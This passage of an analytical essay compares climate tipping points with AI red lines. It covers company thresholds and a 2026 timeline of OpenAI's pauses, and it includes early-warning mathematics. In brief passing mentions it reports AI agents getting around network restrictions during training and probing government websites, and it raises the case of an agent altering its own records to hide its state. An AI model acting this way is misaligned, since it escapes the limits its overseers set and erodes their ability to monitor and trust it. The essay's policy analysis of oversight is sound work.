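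An AI with eight times the time horizon is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Time horizons measure how much work a system can complete, whatever the work is. An AI that finds a flaw in a hospital's network in five minutes may be more dangerous than one that spends a month preparing a company's accounts. The danger also depends on what the system tries to do, which computers and tools it can reach, and how well other people have defended their computers. A government that wants to prevent attacks on hospitals should base its red line on tests of hacking ability, and use rising time horizons mainly as a sign that last year's test results are out of date.

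### What companies did at their own lines

Companies have drawn red lines of this more specific kind. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a High and a Critical level for hacking ability. The Global Call quotes the framework's rule that, at the Critical level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard.

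In 2026 companies reached some of these lines. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and from reports by Reuters, Axios, Semafor and the Associated Press:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for hacking |
| 24 February | Anthropic's new safety policy takes effect, without its earlier unconditional pledge to pause |
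| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level, and pauses internal work on it that does not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused part of its training for two weeks |
| 1 September | OpenAI names Astra its first model at the Critical level |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins a restricted release of Astra |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
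| 28 September | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

An optimist would say that the red lines worked. OpenAI tested its model, announced an unwelcome result and limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI then gave up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A company that competes for customers does not give up a release lightly, and doing so would probably have been harder without rules that staff could point to.

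A pessimist would say that the red lines bent. OpenAI's rule for the Critical level begins with a halt, yet the company began releasing Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached that level. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule, which requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had been preparing since at least 7 August. But OpenAI wrote the rule, ran its own tests and decided for itself that the safeguards were adequate. It may well have judged honestly, but other people whom the model could affect would like a second opinion.

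Anthropic promised in its earlier policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Before it had to pause, it changed the policy so that it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. There is a serious argument for this exception. Suppose one company would build a dangerous system in 12 months and a less careful rival would build one in 14. If only the first company pauses for a year, the danger arrives just two months later, and the rival gets there first. But the exception applies when rivals are close, which is when companies are most tempted to take risks. If every company made the same exception, none would pause in a close race.

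The record also suggests that companies respond more to incidents than to test results. The August pause in training followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Press Trust of India, the September pause followed an incident in which an agent got around network restrictions during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, however, linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. In each case the company acted within weeks or days, which is fast by the standards of climate policy. But stopping only after an incident gives no protection against a first incident that is too large to recover from.

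OpenAI reached the High level about seven months before Critical, which gave it that much time to prepare the stricter safeguards. If the safeguards had needed a year, the High level would have had to be low enough for a model to reach it about five months earlier. No company can know the time between the two levels in advance, but after one or two such intervals it can compare them with how long its safeguards took.

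OpenAI's red line also applies only to OpenAI. A company can withdraw a closed model, much as the world can try to return to 1.5°C, but withdrawing it doesn't stop other developers from building an equally capable one. At the lag AISI measured for hacking, someone could publish the weights of a model with Astra's abilities between January and April 2027, or later if the lag grows. A hospital that started replacing its oldest machines on 1 September would at least have done some of the work by then.

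## Disputes over tipping-point language in climate and AI

Thomä and Caldecott took the phrase "tipping points" from climate science, where some researchers want to stop using it. They think it gives people the wrong idea of how the climate changes and may not persuade anyone to act. Both complaints matter for AI, where writers use the phrase more loosely and have less evidence.

### The case against the phrase

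In the 1950s, the political scientist Morton Grodzins wrote that American neighbourhoods "tipped" when white residents left after the share of other residents reached a certain level. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* made the phrase popular in 2000, and James Hansen applied it to the climate in a 2005 lecture. The phrase has since appeared in more than 2,200 scientific papers on climate.

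In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) begin with the meaning of "tipping point". Researchers now use the term for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation, the breakdown of social cohesion, falling prices for clean energy and cuts in food waste. Gladwell's tipping points were both self-sustaining and abrupt, but the loss of an ice sheet sustains itself without being abrupt by human standards. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice seems to be neither self-amplifying nor irreversible.

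The word "point" can also mislead, because it implies a single threshold that scientists could find. In some models, the Atlantic circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions. No exact temperature separates safety from collapse in these models, however well scientists understand the ocean.

People may disagree about whether a social tipping point would be bad. In December 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels might "reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences". Many of the campaigners he was opposing would have welcomed that outcome.

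Kopp and colleagues asked whether the phrase "tipping point" makes people act, as the scientists who adopted it hoped. They found few studies. A survey of the British public found that people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubts about whether society could respond effectively. In an experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to read about gradual climate change, about tipping points, or about neither. Those who read about tipping points and those who read about gradual change did not differ significantly in how much control they thought people had over the problem. This result counts equally against the claims that the phrase motivates people and that it makes them despair.

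They also argue that democracies tend to change policy after a visible crisis, especially if somebody already has a remedy ready. New York, for example, invested heavily in climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The collapse of an ice sheet doesn't produce a single visible crisis of this kind. Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce that today is the day West Antarctica is collapsing. Flooding in a town would probably do more to change ice-sheet policy than changes in the ice sheet itself.

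Finally, they argue that tipping points are of little use for setting targets. The 2022 reassessment put the Atlantic circulation's threshold between 1.4 and 8°C of warming, and found that the world may already have crossed five other thresholds. A threshold also doesn't show how bad the result will be, since several metres of sea-level rise do far less harm over many centuries than over one or two.

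Kopp and colleagues therefore argue that to use the idea of tipping points in policy, a government should be able to say what it would do if it knew one was near and would not do otherwise. Some coastal planners already allow for rapid ice loss in their worst case without needing the term. For most other tipping points, the only proposals beyond faster emission cuts are emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight. For public use, Kopp and colleagues prefer a term like "potential surprises".

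### Fatalism and the replies

The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours technological solutions, also argues in *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* (2023) that tipping-point language makes people fatalistic. In its account, people hear that the only possible outcomes are perfect climate action and annihilation. When they see that emissions will not fall as fast as activists demand, they conclude that nothing they do matters and go on with their lives.

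A deadline can also distort planning. If the world has "only seven years" left, a geothermal technology that needs fifteen years to mature looks pointless, though it could cut emissions throughout the 2040s. The essay says that eliminating the last, hardest emissions in 2050 is no less valuable than eliminating easier ones today, which is roughly right for peak warming but wrong for a coral reef that has only a few decades left.

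The essay's evidence of fatalism is thin, consisting mostly of nervous jokes that friends make to climate scientists about how doomed everyone is. The essay mainly argues against the idea of a single global threshold beyond which warming would drive itself, an idea that tipping researchers mostly reject too. Armstrong McKay told McKenzie that few papers propose a single global threshold, and that the hypothesis of a self-driven "hothouse Earth" does not yet have much support.

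He conceded to the critics that the phrase can make thresholds sound more definite than they are and can push people towards either emergency engineering or despair. He would keep it because it conveys that some changes lock in for generations, but he wants people to understand that there are still other tipping points to prevent after one has been passed.

Lenton was less conciliatory, telling Grist by email that tipping points are real and well established and that Kopp's paper misrepresented his group's efforts to explain what they mean. Kopp and colleagues don't deny that the Atlantic circulation could collapse, so the dispute is mostly not about whether such changes are real. In Lenton's experience, the phrase "tipping point" helps people understand the risk. He has explained the idea to many audiences, so his experience is some evidence for this, but the listeners who give him positive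 feedback are not a random sample.

In reply to the argument about policy, Milkoreit and Willcock (2025) write in *Governance of Earth system tipping points* that they think uncertainty about a threshold strengthens the case for precaution, because the damage could be severe and irreversible. They also want governments to prepare for three phases: preventing a system from tipping, managing the harm while it reorganises, and adjusting to its new state.

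Much of their advice is ordinary climate policy done faster, such as cutting emissions early and protecting forests, which supports Kopp. But some of it depends on tipping points. Keeping an overshoot short matters much more if a system can recover only for a limited time. Northern Europe may also have to plan for rapid cooling as well as continued warming, which no one would do based on a smooth projection. So the idea of tipping points meets Kopp's standard in a few cases, but probably not in most cases where people use it.

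### Four tests

Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, want to keep the idea of tipping points but share the worry about loose use. They compare the idea to catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of sudden change that became fashionable in the 1970s. Scientists applied that theory to biology, economics and even linguistics, until critics complained that it predicted little and was hard to test.

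One proposed definition, which researchers can check against data, describes a tipping event as a lasting change in which a system responds out of proportion to its driver because of a self-amplifying feedback. A researcher first fits a model in which the response stays proportional to the driver. The system has tipped if the record departs from that model, the system stays in a new regime for at least as long as the transition took, and a known feedback explains the departure.

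This test needs a record of the whole transition, so for an ice sheet it could take centuries. Someone who has to act beforehand needs other tests, and the dispute suggests four:

1. A self-sustaining feedback. Otherwise the change may simply follow the pressure, as Arctic summer sea ice seems to do.
2. A measurable pressure with a threshold. Otherwise nobody can tell how much room is left.
3. Hysteresis. Otherwise people can undo the change by returning to just below the threshold.
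4. A known timescale. Otherwise "tipping" could mean next week or the next millennium.

Börner and Dijkstra would object to using hysteresis in a definition, because a slow system can look irreversible when it hasn't caught up yet. Chandler and colleagues designed their ice-sheet simulations to avoid this problem. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) also allows for reversible tipping points. A change can therefore fail the hysteresis test and still be a tipping point by some definitions, but calling it a point of no return would be misleading.

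Two claims about AI from 2026 show the difference these tests make. Thomä and Caldecott warn that crossing their silicon boundaries could lead to irreversible tipping points in society. Park and colleagues make a narrower claim, that people lose most of their skills once AI comes close enough to an expert's ability. Here they are beside an ice sheet:

| Test | West Antarctic ice sheet | Silicon boundaries | Park and colleagues' model of skills |
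|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining feedback | Yes | Plausible for some boundaries | Yes, in the model |
| Measurable pressure with a threshold | Ocean temperature, close to today's | No values yet | AI ability, at roughly 0.80 to 0.90 of an expert's |
| Hysteresis | Yes, in simulations | Claimed but not shown | Yes, in the model |
| Known timescale | Roughly, centuries to millennia | No | No |

The silicon boundaries pass the feedback test at most. The model of skills passes both that test and the hysteresis test, at least in theory. If AI became slightly worse after people had lost their skills, it would still do the work better than they could, so they would keep delegating. The model also gives a number for the threshold, but only in terms of AI's exam scores. The twelve-week study of doctors addresses timing for only one skill.

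Thomä and Caldecott may still be right about the danger, but a regulator can't yet calculate a safety margin from their warning. Park's claim is easier to use, partly because it is easier to refute. If AI passes 90% of an expert's ability at some task and people who delegate the task to it keep their skills for years, Park's model is wrong about that task.

### Slower recovery as a warning

If a threshold exists but nobody knows where it is, the system's own behaviour may show that it is near. The reason is clearest for the ball in the syrup, which moves according to

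τ dx/dt = x² + μ

Below the threshold μ is negative, and the valley floor is at x = −√(−μ). Suppose a small shock moves the ball a distance y from the floor. Putting x = −√(−μ) + y into the equation makes the terms without y cancel, and y² is small enough to ignore. That leaves

dy/dt ≈ −(2√(−μ)/τ) × y

The ball therefore returns at a rate of 2√(−μ)/τ. As the pressure approaches the threshold, μ approaches zero and the valley flattens. The pull on the ball weakens, so the recovery rate also approaches zero.

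Slower recovery leaves two traces in a series of measurements. Each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, because the last shock has not yet faded. This resemblance is called autocorrelation. The measurements also spread more widely around their average, because new shocks arrive on top of old ones, so the variance rises. For a system with τ of one year and small random shocks of constant size:

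| Distance below threshold (−μ) | Recovery rate per year | Time for a shock to fade to 37% | Autocorrelation from year to year | Variance, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 year | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 years | 0.82 | 10 |

These signals are useful only if the pressure rises slowly compared with the recovery. In the last row, a shock takes five years to fade, so if the pressure covered the remaining distance in one year, the slowing would hardly have time to show. A system that tips because the pressure rose too fast, or because of random variation, may give little or no warning of this kind.

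The record also has to be long. With 30 yearly measurements, an estimated autocorrelation of 0.37 has a typical error of about 0.17, so a rise to 0.55 could easily be chance. With 300 measurements, the error is about 0.05. Continuous measurements of the Atlantic circulation go back only to 2004. Even in a long record, the variance can rise just because the shocks got bigger. Global Tipping Points (2023) suggests that deep learning, trained on models of particular tipping elements, might eventually predict their thresholds more accurately.

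Finally, no part of the system may conceal the system's state. Ice meets this condition, but an AI agent that alters its own records does not.

None of these conditions holds for a fast AI takeover. Time horizons double every three or four months, and companies replace their models so often that few systems have a long record. Researchers can train a predictor on tested models of ocean currents, but no tested model of an AI takeover exists.

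Gradual loss of control is more promising. Hospitals and tax offices change over years, keep long records, and are not usually trying to deceive anyone about how they work. Researchers may even be able to measure recovery directly, since every failure of an AI service is a small shock. Suppose a hospital's AI system fails for a day in 2027 and the staff clear the backlog in two days, but after another one-day failure in 2029 they need nine. A bad flu season or a cut in staff could explain the slower recovery, and since nobody has shown that hospitals have a threshold of this kind, the change would not predict when the hospital would cross one. But it would be a good reason to find out whether the staff could still manage without the system.

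### Deadlines and delayed harm

An accurate warning can come years before the harm, and what people make of it in the meantime depends partly on what they think the words mean. Macneill, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *An Up-HILL Battle*, asked 29 employees of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, to write down what several climate terms meant to them. For "tipping point", the most common answers were "point of no return", from 12 people, and "irreversible", from 11. A scientist who says warming has passed a tipping point may mean only that it has crossed a threshold, but many listeners take this to mean that it is too late.

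One participant thought that overly dramatic language could leave people feeling "paralysed". The participants were volunteers at a climate research organisation, so they don't represent the public. Macneill and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and found no evidence that messages about tipping points make people see more risk, feel more able to help, or take action. Few studies have tested this, so an effect could still exist.

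A long delay can give people two opposite reasons to do nothing. Someone who hears that the sea will take 2,000 years to rise four metres may decide that it isn't his problem. If he hears instead that the ice is already lost, he may decide that cutting emissions is pointless. Kopp and colleagues explain the complacent reaction by citing psychological research suggesting that people respond most readily to threats that seem certain and close. They offer the fatalistic reaction as a hypothesis. Both reactions overlook that emission cuts could still slow the rise.

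Deadlines seem to solve this problem by making the threat feel close, but people can see when one passes without the expected disaster. Kopp and colleagues found many references to "the 1.5°C tipping point" in both news reports and scientific papers. Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that even people at the climate negotiations commonly confused the political target with a physical threshold. The year 2024 was more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial levels, and no ice sheet visibly collapsed. If long-term warming passes 1.5°C in about four years and life goes on much as before, people who expected abrupt change may trust the next warning less. Kopp and colleagues call this a false alarm effect. They have not shown that it will happen, but researchers could test it by surveying the same people's trust in climate warnings before and after warming passes 1.5°C.

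An uneventful decade provides very little evidence about whether a slow change is committed. Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points* notes that a system may tip long before the full changes become apparent. West Antarctica's ice, for example, might retreat slowly for centuries before the fast phase of its collapse. People could therefore be unable to tell a true warning from a false one for many generations.

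Scientists can reduce this problem by saying what people should expect to see, and when. In the example of the invented ice cap, someone who announces in 2070 that it is too late to save the ice should add that the port will probably stay dry until 2150, so that dry streets in 2100 are no reason to doubt her.

Comparable evidence about AI warnings is lacking. The climate results are only a rough guide, partly because AI forecasts have much nearer dates. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, and although its authors mostly expected the events later, readers who remember only the title may consider the forecast refuted if 2028 passes without them.

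In the scenario, life improves so much after commitment that people trust the AI more and more. If events followed that path, the warning would lose credibility just when it had come true. But this also gives any forecaster an excuse, because they can always say that the catastrophe is already locked in and nobody has noticed.

Forecasters can avoid that excuse by making a checkable prediction in advance. Chan and colleagues' extrapolation, for example, implies that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take a person several months. If AI is nowhere near that by the end of 2028, the trend has broken, and forecasts that depend on it deserve less weight.

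Researchers could also repeat the climate experiment using messages about AI risk. They could randomly assign one group to read that the risk is growing gradually, another to read that a point of no return may come by 2028, and a third to read nothing about risk. In 2029, they could ask all three groups how worried they are and whom they trust. They would need to recruit the participants before the deadline passes.
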